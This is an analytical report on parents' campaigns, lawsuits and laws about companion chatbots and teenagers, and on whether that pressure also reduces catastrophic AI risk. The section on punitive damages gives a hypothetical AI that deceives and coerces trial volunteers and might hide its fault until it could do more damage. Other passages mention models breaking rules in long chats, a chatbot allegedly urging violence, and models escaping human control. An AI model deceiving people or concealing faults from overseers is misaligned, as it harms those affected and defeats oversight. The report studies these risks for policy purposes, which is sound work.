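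The two comparisons that Knox and colleagues use also support different policies. A ban protects teenagers only if they do worse with chatbots than without them, while a design rule is justified if the company could have built a better chatbot. A teenager might be better off with ChatGPT than with nobody to talk to, yet still get a bad response in a crisis. The product tests compare chatbots only with one another, so they support design rules much more than bans.

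### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners don't accept that lawmakers should wait for better studies, and the arithmetic of rare events supports them. If a companion chatbot caused one death for every 100,000 teenagers who used it, a trial with 981 participants would almost certainly record no deaths. Among two million teenage users, roughly the number Character.AI had before its ban, there would be 20. A small trial that finds little average harm therefore can't rule out a risk that most parents would consider intolerable.

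But precaution is harder to apply when the product may also save lives. If chatbots persuade some teenagers to seek help, banning them could cause deaths too, and those would be even harder to detect, because no parent would know to blame the ban. Uncertainty better justifies measures that burden users little, such as crisis referrals and tests of how a model behaves in long conversations. It may also justify keeping romantic companions from minors, who seem to lose little by it. It is a much weaker reason to bar minors from general-purpose chatbots, which many use for schoolwork.

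Some campaigners deny that they want such a ban. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which Common Sense Media supported, would have kept companion chatbots from children only if they were "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, fearing that it might unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots at all. Its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses.

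Because the bill used the word "capable", a strict court could have read it as a ban on nearly every companion chatbot. Developers can make harmful replies rare, but they can't prove that a language model will never produce one. Even Claude, which did best in the Singapore tests, sometimes gave harmful replies. A limit on how often a chatbot gives such replies would have been easier to meet and to test.

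The campaigners also point out that the companies hold the best evidence. OpenAI knows how long teenagers talk to its models, what they talk about and how the models reply. A company that doesn't share such data is in a weak position to complain that its critics lack proof. OpenAI could introduce a new safeguard to a random half of accounts and compare the two groups, as technology companies often do with new features, and outside researchers could check the analysis. Researchers would also need health data, with families' consent, because the company's records would not show who later died or recovered.

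California's SB 243 will provide some data because, according to ITIF, it requires companion-chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. The totals should help regulators see whether the safeguards are operating, but they will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's 1.2 million figure, since a rise could mean more distress, more users or better detection.

### The courts and minors' access

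Whether a court upholds an access law depends heavily on how strictly it reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, which judges usually apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content, the government must show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court applied a more lenient test when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic sites in June 2025, because states may keep such material from minors. That reasoning could also support a ban on sexual chatbot conversations with children. A ban on companion chatbots would be harder to defend, since it would also cover lawful conversations about friendship or school.

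No court appears to have ruled yet on a law that limits minors' access to chatbots. The closest rulings concern social media and app stores. Many come from suits by NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok. In 2026, courts have ruled both for and against these laws.

Two federal trial judges have blocked state social media laws for now. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that in February a judge in Virginia halted daily time limits for minors on social media. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that in June a judge in Nebraska blocked age verification and parental consent requirements but let the state require a dashboard on which parents can monitor posts and messages.

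States have done better in the higher courts. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reports that in March the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an order blocking California's design code for children's services. In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law on minors' access to social media, the ruling that Masnick attacked. NetChoice plans to take that case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). Georgia won in October over a law restricting social media for under-16s, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

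The Supreme Court has let Texas require minors to get a parent's permission to download most apps while lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). The law presumably covers chatbot apps, but teenagers can also reach many chatbots through a web browser.

Unlike social media, chatbots raise the question of whether text with no human author counts as speech. Judge Conway left it open in Garcia's case. Even if such text isn't speech, teenagers' own messages are, and teenagers can argue that they have a right to receive the replies. Lawsuits over defective design avoid age checks but still raise the speech question. The question could therefore also affect the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley that would apply product-liability law to AI systems, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier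 in Debate Over Online Speech* reports.

California may provide the first real test. In September 2026 Newsom signed a group of child-safety bills, including one that requires AI companies to adopt safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that the package also limits chatbot sessions. The safeguards look easier to defend than the session limits, which resemble the time limits the Virginia judge blocked.

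In any such case, the limited evidence of harm could matter as much as the legal theory. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. The Cato Institute expects the GUARD Act to fail for a similar reason. If judges apply strict scrutiny, a state defending a chatbot ban will need better evidence about teenagers than a four-week study of adults can provide.

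## Two views on whether this pressure reduces catastrophic risk

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk welcome the parents' campaign because they think it will create rules and institutions that also help reduce larger dangers. Others expect lawmakers to spend their limited attention on narrow rules and fail to address those dangers.

### The tools both causes want

Child-safety groups want companies to test chatbots before release, submit to outside audits, report incidents and pay for the harm they cause. People worried about catastrophic risk ask for the same four things, though they have different harms in mind.

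*Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, a late-2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, suggests that safety testing meant to protect children could, if applied broadly, also help with models that might assist in making biological weapons or escape human control. In the article, Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, compares a chatbot to a child's car seat. He says a new seat has to pass tests, and nobody may use it if a child would fly out of it in a crash. Weiss thinks everyone would benefit if companies had to ask what harm their products do and how to stop it.

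Child-safety rules could set a precedent for catastrophic risk by establishing that a company must test its model and that somebody else can stop the release. Once a legislature has accepted that for one kind of harm, adding a second kind is a smaller step. The tests themselves would not carry over, because a chatbot that responds perfectly to a suicidal teenager may still give expert help to someone growing a pathogen.

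Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, gives a broader reason to expect shared benefits. She told Transformer that governments can regulate either the harms a product causes or how a company makes it. She prefers the second, known as safety by design, because it also offers some protection against risks nobody has thought of yet. She also said that chatbots' flattery works on adults too, so fixing it would help everyone.

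Some of the parents agree. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported from the September 2025 Senate hearing that child-safety and AI-safety advocates had growing common ground. Matthew Raine told the senators that parental controls were "the very, very minimum", and that he didn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son.

### The audit in the original AB 1064

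California's legislature considered a bill, AB 1064, that used most of these tools at once. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025 in partnership with Common Sense Media. The original bill was much more like a licensing system than the version Governor Newsom vetoed that October, which mainly banned certain products for children.

Under the April 2025 text of the *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (2025), a nine-member state board would have sorted AI products that children were likely to use into four levels of risk. Developers of high-risk products would have had to assess them before and after release. From July 2028, every developer covered by the bill would have had to submit its product to an independent auditor, on a schedule that depended on the risk. The auditor would have had to notify the board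 promptly of any substantial violation. Developers would have had 30 days to report any incident in which a product harmed a child. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations to the attorney general and let injured children sue for punitive damages.

Much of this would suit a law on catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that Bauer-Kahan had modelled the bill on the European Union's AI Act, which also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A companion bill, AB 1405, would have set standards for AI auditors. Auditors who had learned to examine ChatGPT for risks to children, and had gained access to OpenAI's documents, could later have examined it for catastrophic risks.

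But the bill defined an "adverse impact" as harm to a child's health, safety, privacy, education or access to essential services. A pandemic would harm children's health, so an ambitious board might have stretched the definition to cover that risk, but nothing in the bill encouraged it to. The bill's examples of risky products were companion chatbots, face scanning, social scoring, school discipline and advertising. The bill also applied only to products that children were likely to use or that companies used on children, so a company could have kept a dangerous model for its own researchers without an audit.

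Weiss still prefers the original to the "watered-down" bill that reached Newsom. California legislators had dropped the board and the audits by the 23 May 2025 version. Audits returned in the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a proposed ballot measure, but only to check compliance with its child-safety rules.

### Children as a way into politics

The other argument for transfer is political. Weiss says that concern for children "has caused safety to become a conversation in AI", whereas politicians had previously talked mostly about beating China. A senator who has held a hearing on chatbots has staff who understand them and a public position to defend, so he may be more willing to listen to a scientist worried about bioweapons.

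Child-safety groups can also protect laws they had no part in writing. In December 2025 a coalition of them told President Trump that they had spent six months organising against a moratorium on state AI laws and against preemption (*Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, Institute for Family Studies, 2025). They were defending state laws on children, but broad preemption could also have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk. Parents can therefore help protect those laws even if they don't care about catastrophic risk.

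Lawsuits may help in a similar way. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability, the duty to pay for wrongful harm, as the default way the United States now governs the most advanced AI. If so, rulings on whether a chatbot is a product, or on what its maker should have foreseen, also affect the rules for more dangerous systems.

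### The worry about narrow laws

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, told Transformer he was glad that policymakers took child safety seriously but feared a "patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". A company might then have to satisfy one state on age checks, another on crisis referrals and a third on companion features, while nobody examined its most dangerous models. Brundage would prefer lawmakers to start with federal rules on transparency and auditing for all the leading companies, with risks to children as one part.

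Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks companies have an interest in keeping the laws narrow. Leicht argues in *AI & Child Safety* that teenagers will get around age limits, and that the limits will then help companies shift blame. After another death, a company could say that its system had worked and that the child or the parents had evaded it. A narrow fix would also remove the most upsetting cases from the news, which would remove the pressure for broader rules. Leicht still calls the moment a rare opportunity to start regulating frontier AI, if lawmakers refuse to settle for age limits.

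About a week later, Leicht was more pessimistic. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argued that most rules inspired by popular issues such as jobs and child safety do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, and that attaching a frontier-safety clause to a popular bill rarely works. If a child-safety bill were one vote short and the last senator wanted that clause removed, child-safety groups would have to risk their own bill to save the clause, and Leicht saw little reason to think they would. He also expected the industry to spend money opposing such clauses. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had announced $100 million. It might not be able to defeat a bill to protect children, but it could get a clause removed if few voters had heard of it.

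Politicians can separate child safety from catastrophic risk. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* describes a federal framework that addresses child safety and preempts state laws but omits biological risk and loss of control. Parents could even end up on the opposite side from people worried about catastrophe. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* reports on negotiations over a package that would include the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was involved, promised that it would not preempt every state law on AI or child safety. But if the package spared child-safety laws and overrode those on frontier AI, the campaign's success would have weakened protection against catastrophe.

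### Leicht's warning about mass movements

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht advises against going further and building a popular movement against AI's catastrophic risks, as some people would. He argues that a movement needs simple, fixed demands, while useful policy on advanced AI keeps changing. For instance, a movement founded to stop training at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand. Members of an AI safety movement also couldn't tell whether they were succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the number stops falling. Leicht expects an AI safety movement to drift towards more popular grievances about technology and draw AI safety into partisan fights.

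Leicht also fears that organisers would discredit support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, and he attributes this partly to their belief that the opposition to it was genuine. If funders worried about catastrophic risk had been known to have organised the callers, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed those callers.

Little of this applies to the parents. Their demands are concrete, and nobody can plausibly accuse Megan Garcia of pretending to care. Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. His warning matters more for anyone who hopes to use the parents' campaign for another purpose. Opponents already allege such use. *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile opinion piece in The Dossier, calls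 the child-safety language in one state bill, HB 286, "window dressing" for rules on frontier developers. The charge may be unfair, since a bill can openly address both subjects, but it could still make child-safety groups wary of such alliances.

### Two demands compared

Child-safety pressure might also fail to reduce catastrophic risk even if every campaigner wanted to help. The argument is that pressure works on companies only under certain conditions, and demands about catastrophic risk rarely meet them.

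Character.AI met one demand when it removed open-ended chat for minors. A different kind of demand would be for a company to halt a training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a new model) when tests show that the model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

| | Removing open-ended chat for minors | Halting a training run at a danger threshold |
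|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Named teenagers, whose parents testify | None yet; potentially anyone |
| Harm already done | Deaths and injuries alleged in lawsuits | A forecast |
| Testable from an ordinary account | Yes, in an afternoon | No; the model is still inside the company |
| Cost to the company | Some users and their revenue | Possibly its next product and its place in the race |
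| Loss from acting alone | Some users move to rivals | Rivals may build the same model anyway |

Victims matter to these campaigns because they or their families can sue and because people remember them. Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025, involving six adults and four minors. Seven of the ten had died by suicide. These few families had already brought about a Senate hearing. A catastrophe might kill millions, but nobody can identify its victims beforehand. Courts also generally require an injury before they award damages, so the families' main means of pressure can't be used against a future danger.

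Outsiders can easily check whether a company has met the first demand. ParentsTogether's researchers needed only some Character.AI accounts and about 50 hours. They could return after the ban, claim to be 14 and see whether the ban worked. The public can't use a half-trained model, so outsiders would depend on the company to let them in or to report its own results honestly. This difference is smaller once a model is on sale, because testers can then ask it for dangerous help much as they ask about self-harm.

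Stopping a training run could also cost a leading AI company far more than child-safety restrictions have cost chatbot companies. Character.AI gave up about a tenth of its users, which was painful for a small company, and OpenAI lost much less from its teen restrictions. Stopping a training run could threaten a leading AI company's whole business. According to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, although it had reportedly lost $5 billion the year before. That valuation depended largely on models OpenAI had not yet built.

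A company that acts alone to protect children still achieves something. Some of Character.AI's teenage users probably went to worse apps, but the company could at least stop its own characters from harming them. But a company that halts frontier development alone may lose its lead and leave the world just as exposed, if a competitor trains a similar model six months later. Companies therefore have reason to prefer a joint pause. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, which is much easier for a company than stopping alone.

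The comparison is somewhat unfair, because halting a training run is about the most demanding frontier-safety commitment. Publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents or letting in outside testers is far less demanding, and a company loses little by doing it first. The structural argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that parents' pressure will ever make a company stop training, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could help pass a law on reporting or testing.

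### Why liability deters catastrophe poorly

Lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent disasters it expects to pay for, but this incentive is limited because nobody can collect more money than the company has. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay for the harm "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell for the point that such a party ignores any liability beyond its assets.

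Suppose a company has assets A and takes a risk that has probability p of causing harm H. On average, it can expect to pay no more than

p × min(H, A),

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. In an ordinary death case H is far below A, so the company faces the full cost if the plaintiffs can prove their claims.

A company worth $1 trillion might have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion (0.1% of $10 trillion), but the company's expected liability is at most $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion). Society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than $10 billion, while fear of lawsuits would justify spending at most $1 billion.

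The gap is even wider for precautions that would make a catastrophe smaller. Cutting the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $9 billion to society on average but nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. The $1 billion figure is also an upper limit, because victims might fail to prove what caused the disaster, and after a large enough one there might be no working courts.

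Most AI companies also could not pay a trillion dollars. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, considers a smaller disaster costing $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much. When he wrote, many AI start-ups probably could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI.

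Trout adds a distinction between harm to customers and harm to strangers, which counts against the view that child-safety pressure also reduces catastrophic risk. When a product hurts its own customers, they can leave, so the market adds to the pressure from the courts. A parent who reads about Character.AI, for example, can delete it. But the victims of an engineered virus might never have used the model that helped to make it, so they could not put pressure on the company by leaving. Companies therefore have more reason to fix the harms that child-safety campaigners complain about than harms to strangers.

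A company has a reason to avoid a global catastrophe even without fear of liability, because its executives would die too. But they would bear a tiny share of the total loss and might keep a large share of the profits, so they could rationally accept a gamble that is terrible for everyone else.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which rival frontier companies would jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, with the riskiest contributing most. If five companies worth $1 trillion each shared liability in the example above, the maximum expected payment would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion. That would still cover only half the expected harm, but it would give the companies a strong reason to monitor one another.

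### Weil's reply: punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting punitive damages before such a disaster, in smaller cases that reveal the same kind of danger.

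In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough honest volunteers, so it tricks or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Neither the developer nor the user wanted the system to deceive people. A more capable system with the same fault might hide it until it could do far more damage. The patients' lawsuit is therefore a chance to make the developer pay damages for risking a catastrophe that it happened to avoid.

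*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. C_P is the plaintiff's injury in dollars, and C_T is the total expected harm for which victims could collect damages. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury would also halve that risk, E_P is 1; if they would cut the risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries for which victims could collect damages.

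In the example above, N would be $9 billion, the expected harm minus what the company could pay. A patient who had suffered 1% of the collectable harm, in a case of average relevance to the larger danger, would receive $90 million in punitive damages. If precautions against her injury would not reduce the larger danger, she would receive none.

American courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to allow such damages. He would also have the law treat frontier AI like dynamite or pet tigers, whose owners pay for the damage even if they were careful, and require developers to carry insurance. He was still presenting these proposals at Harvard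 in February 2026.

Juries would also have to estimate N, on which experts disagree enormously. Weil argues in an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), that a regulator who writes safety rules needs to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it, whereas a jury needs to know only how large it is. This is a fair reply to people who prefer detailed regulation, but it doesn't make N any easier to estimate.

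A more serious limit is that there may be too few near misses. In the example, the catastrophe costs ten times what the company can pay, so recovering the full amount would require at least ten expected near misses for every catastrophe. If only $20 billion were available, it would require 500. Weil concedes that his plan fails if dangerous systems give few warnings. He also worries that companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without reducing the large risk, which is why he emphasizes E_P so heavily.

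### Whether a chatbot suicide is a near miss

The parents' cases can be judged with Weil's formula by asking whether a company's cheapest way to prevent another such death would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Most of the changes so far would not reduce catastrophic risk. Age prediction, parental alerts and the end of open-ended chat for minors may protect teenagers, but they leave the underlying model as capable and as hard to control as before. If these are the cheapest precautions, E_P is close to zero and, however terrible the death, a court using Weil's formula should add nothing to damages for catastrophic risk.

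Some possible causes of the deaths are more fundamental. OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence. If the model breaks such rules after a few hundred messages, its developer doesn't fully control it, and a method that made models follow rules reliably could also help control more dangerous ones. If that method halved the number of deaths and cut catastrophic risk by 5%, E_P would be 0.1, which is small but still matters when N is in the billions. Leicht doubts that current models are especially good at planting delusions, but he sees the suicides as an early sign of what highly persuasive systems could do to anyone.

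The cause could also be how a company decides to release a model. The Raines allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard before it launched GPT-4o. If documents showed that managers had overruled safety staff to meet a launch date, the remedy would be to give those staff the power to delay a release. That power would be just as valuable if the concern were that a model could help someone make a bioweapon.

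Cases about adults probably fit Weil's idea better than those about children, because an age limit doesn't protect adults. To protect a 40-year-old from psychosis, a company has to change the model or how it monitors conversations. Suits over violence against others fit even better. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* describes one, Gavalas v. Google, which alleges that Gemini encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide.

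A teenager's suicide is a weak example of a near miss unless the evidence reveals a failure of control or a reckless decision to release the chatbot. The campaign's focus on children gives it political strength but makes its lawsuits less useful against catastrophe, because companies can offer a remedy that applies only to children.

### Findings that would favour each view

A frontier-safety law passed soon after a child-safety scandal would be poor evidence by itself that child-safety pressure carries over to catastrophic risk. AI became much more capable during the same years, which could have increased concern about each issue separately. Better evidence would come from tracing a particular decision to the campaign, or from comparing companies and legislatures that faced a lot of child-safety pressure with others that faced little.

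These findings would favour transfer:

- Drafts, votes or sponsors' statements show that a duty on catastrophic risk passed because child-safety groups supported it.
- A court in a chatbot case orders a company to change how it tests or releases all its models, or a later case about dangerous capabilities relies on the ruling.
- A company under pressure over children gives its safety staff or outside testers new powers that also cover catastrophic risks.
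- In an experiment, people who read about harm to children become more willing to support limits on the most capable models.

These would count against it:

- Legislators pass the protections for children and cut the frontier-safety clauses from the same bill, or accept the preemption of frontier laws in return.
- OpenAI and Meta add teen protections while leaving their frontier-safety commitments unchanged or weakening them.
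- Companies that faced little pressure over children adopt equally strong commitments at about the same time.
- Settlements and rulings lead only to age checks, parental controls and payments.
- People who learn about harm to children want more protection for children but show no more concern about catastrophe, or less.

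## Did the campaigns cause the changes?

We should establish whether child-safety pressure caused the changes campaigners wanted for children before asking whether it reduces catastrophic risk. Companies often announced protections within days of a lawsuit or a hearing, which suggests that it did, but they may have been planning to act anyway. The campaign caused a change only if, without it, the company would have acted later, done less or done nothing.

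### What came just before each change

| Change | Shortly before it |
|---|---|
| **Character.AI** | |
| October 2024: measures against sexual chats with minors | Megan Garcia's suit, which became public the same day |
| 29 October 2025: end of open-ended chat for minors | New lawsuits and a Senate hearing that autumn; a federal inquiry seven weeks earlier; the GUARD Act the day before |
| **OpenAI** | |
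| 26 August 2025: promise of parental controls | A letter from attorneys general the day before; the Raines' suit the same day |
| 16 September 2025: plan to predict users' ages | The federal inquiry five days earlier; the Senate hearing the same day |
| 18 August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit in June |
| **Meta** | |
| August 2025: removal of the passages on romantic talk with children | Questions from Reuters |
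| Late August 2025: interim rules for teenagers | The Reuters report two weeks earlier; the attorneys general's letter that week; Common Sense Media's rating about a day earlier |
| January 2026: suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters | New Mexico's approaching trial |

These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because so many events were putting pressure on chatbot companies at the time. There were eight in the eleven weeks from 14 August to 29 October 2025: the Reuters report, the attorneys general's letter, the Raines' suit, the Meta AI rating, the federal inquiry, the Senate hearing, the signing of California's SB 243 and the introduction of the GUARD Act. An announcement made on a random day in that period would have about a one in five chance of falling on the day of one of these events or the day after.

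One close match in timing is therefore weak evidence that a campaign caused a change. Several are harder to attribute to chance, but companies choose when to announce changes, so the dates reflect publicity decisions more than when the companies decided to act. For instance, Character.AI's ban relied on an age-assurance model that the company must have started building well before senators introduced the GUARD Act. The bill may have affected when the company announced the ban, but it can't have prompted the company to start building the model.

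### How the parents influenced regulators

Perhaps the companies changed because of pressure from government rather than from parents. By October 2025 they had heard from state attorneys general, a federal agency and Congress.

The attorneys general wrote first, sending a letter on 25 August 2025 to the largest AI companies, to Character.AI, and to the makers of three smaller companion apps, Chai, Nomi and Replika (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, 2025). They wrote mainly because of Meta's leaked guidelines, but they also cited allegations that chatbots had encouraged teenagers towards suicide and murder. 404 Media (2025) reported that they admitted watchdogs had responded too slowly to social media and added, "Lesson learned." They threatened to hold companies responsible for knowingly harming children, though the letter imposed no duties.

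On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, announced that it had ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children, restricted children's use, approved characters and made money from users' attention. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under the FTC's power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The FTC was therefore not accusing the companies of breaking the law, but they had to answer. PPC Land gives the deadline as 45 days after a company received its order, which would have fallen a few days before Character.AI announced its ban. That fits the company's statement that regulators had been asking about open-ended chat.

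The GUARD Act followed on 28 October. The bill would bar minors from AI companions and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a qualified professional, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

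The bill was a distant threat when Character.AI acted, and Congress still hasn't agreed on a law. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed its own child-safety package in June. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four competing bills, some on chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless."

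Parents influenced much of this government action. The *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), by one of the three commissioners behind the federal inquiry, began with the death of Adam Raine, whose parents had sued 16 days earlier. In remarks that Capitol Releases published, a senator who had worked with Hawley on AI told colleagues that the GUARD Act resulted partly from the hearing with Garcia and Matthew Raine. Parents attended the bill's introduction, as Fairplay's *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025) noted, and watched the committee vote. They also encouraged one another; the anonymous mother who testified beside Garcia told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Garcia had given her the courage to sue Character.AI.

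Often a campaign and a regulator both cause a change, as when a parent's testimony persuades a regulator to act and the regulator then persuades a company. But the parents weren't responsible for everything the government did. The same senator said that he and Hawley had begun working on AI in 2023, before any of these lawsuits. Another federal commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had called for a study of companion bots before the agency ordered one, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). Without the parents, the government would probably still have applied some pressure, but later and with less public support.

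### xAI and the smaller companion apps

The letter and the federal orders went both to companies that parents had sued over teenagers' deaths and to companies they had not sued. If government pressure alone were enough to cause the changes, the two groups should have responded in roughly the same way.

xAI received both the letter and an order, but seems to have done much less than Character.AI or OpenAI to protect teenagers from its companions. That August it had released a "Spicy" video mode without trying to keep minors out, according to Revolving Door Project. Five months later, Common Sense Media still rated Grok "Unacceptable" for teenagers.

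xAI did restrict the editing of photographs of real people in January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images. Most of the legal pressure on it has also concerned images, including a suit that three Tennessee teenagers filed in March 2026. The company seems to have given ground mainly on the issue where it faced direct pressure, which supports the view that such pressure matters.

There is less evidence about the smaller apps. Common Sense Media rated Nomi and Replika "Unacceptable" in April 2025, and Replika still did badly in the Singapore tests more than a year later. Neither app is known to have made a change as large as Character.AI's. But both companies already described their apps as services for adults, so they had no official teen version to close. They could have checked ages more strictly, but that would have been less visible.

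The comparison favours the parents, but it covers only a few very different companies. Character.AI had unusually young users and famous plaintiffs. Elon Musk has marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and small developers have less money for plaintiffs to pursue. Any of these differences could explain part of the result.

Character.AI's characters did no better than Grok for adult users in the Singapore tests. The company had changed who could use its chatbots much more than how the chatbots behaved. This is roughly what one would expect if it was responding to a campaign about children, since a general concern about safety would have given it reason to improve the characters for adults too.

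### Character.AI

The case that the campaigns caused the changes is strongest for Character.AI, although the company disputes it. The company attributed the ban to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits. Chief executive Karandeep Anand told TIME the following month that the timing was unrelated to the lawsuits, and that Garcia had sued before he took over. He said he had acted partly because new research suggested that long-term chatbot use could be unhealthy, citing work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy.

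Research alone doesn't convincingly explain Character.AI's ban, because OpenAI knew of the same findings, and had produced some of them, but kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. Character.AI's new chief executive took over after the lawsuits began, but he still had to deal with them. Five families had sued the company by the time of the ban. Garcia's case had reached the exchange of documents, which might have shown what executives said to one another about the ban, but it settled before any court could make a finding about the company's motives.

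Character.AI may also have been moving away from chat already. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reports that the company had been adding video and interactive stories since June 2025. These gave it something else to offer teenagers, which made it easier to ban them from chat. But the company was still working on the replacement service for under-18s when it announced the ban, according to Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. A company carrying out a long-standing plan would probably have finished the replacement first, especially when young people were at the core of its business.

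State legislation does little to explain the ban on minors. Governor Newsom had vetoed California's proposed restrictions on companion chatbots earlier that month, and SB 243, which he signed, let minors keep chatting. Legal costs are a better explanation, but the families created those costs by suing. Closing the service to minors could reduce the number of new suits, though it couldn't undo past harm or end existing ones. Investors may also have pressed for the ban, but there is little public evidence that they did, and they would probably have been worried about the same lawsuits.

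Matthew Bergman, the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center and a lawyer for several of the families, said in NBC News' *Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide* that the ban "never would have happened if Megan had not come forward," and also credited the parents who followed her. He told Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way. Bergman has an interest in showing that lawsuits work. His co-counsel, the Tech Justice Law Project, shared the credit more widely, listing Garcia's suit, investigations by state attorneys general and the later cases together in its *TJLP Statement on Character.AI's New Age Restriction* (2025).

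Garcia told NBC News that the ban came "about three years too late." She did not believe the company had acted simply to be a good corporate citizen, because a good corporate citizen would not have released the chatbots to children.

Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, gave the lawsuits some credit. She described the ban to Bloomberg Government as self-regulation, comparable to age ratings for films, but thought more companies might check users' ages in response to government investigations and the public outcry that the litigation had generated.

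Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors only after a year in which more families sued and regulators began asking questions. Without pressure from parents, it would probably have kept some form of open-ended chat for teenagers for longer. It is much less certain how much the lawsuits mattered compared with the news reports and the regulators.
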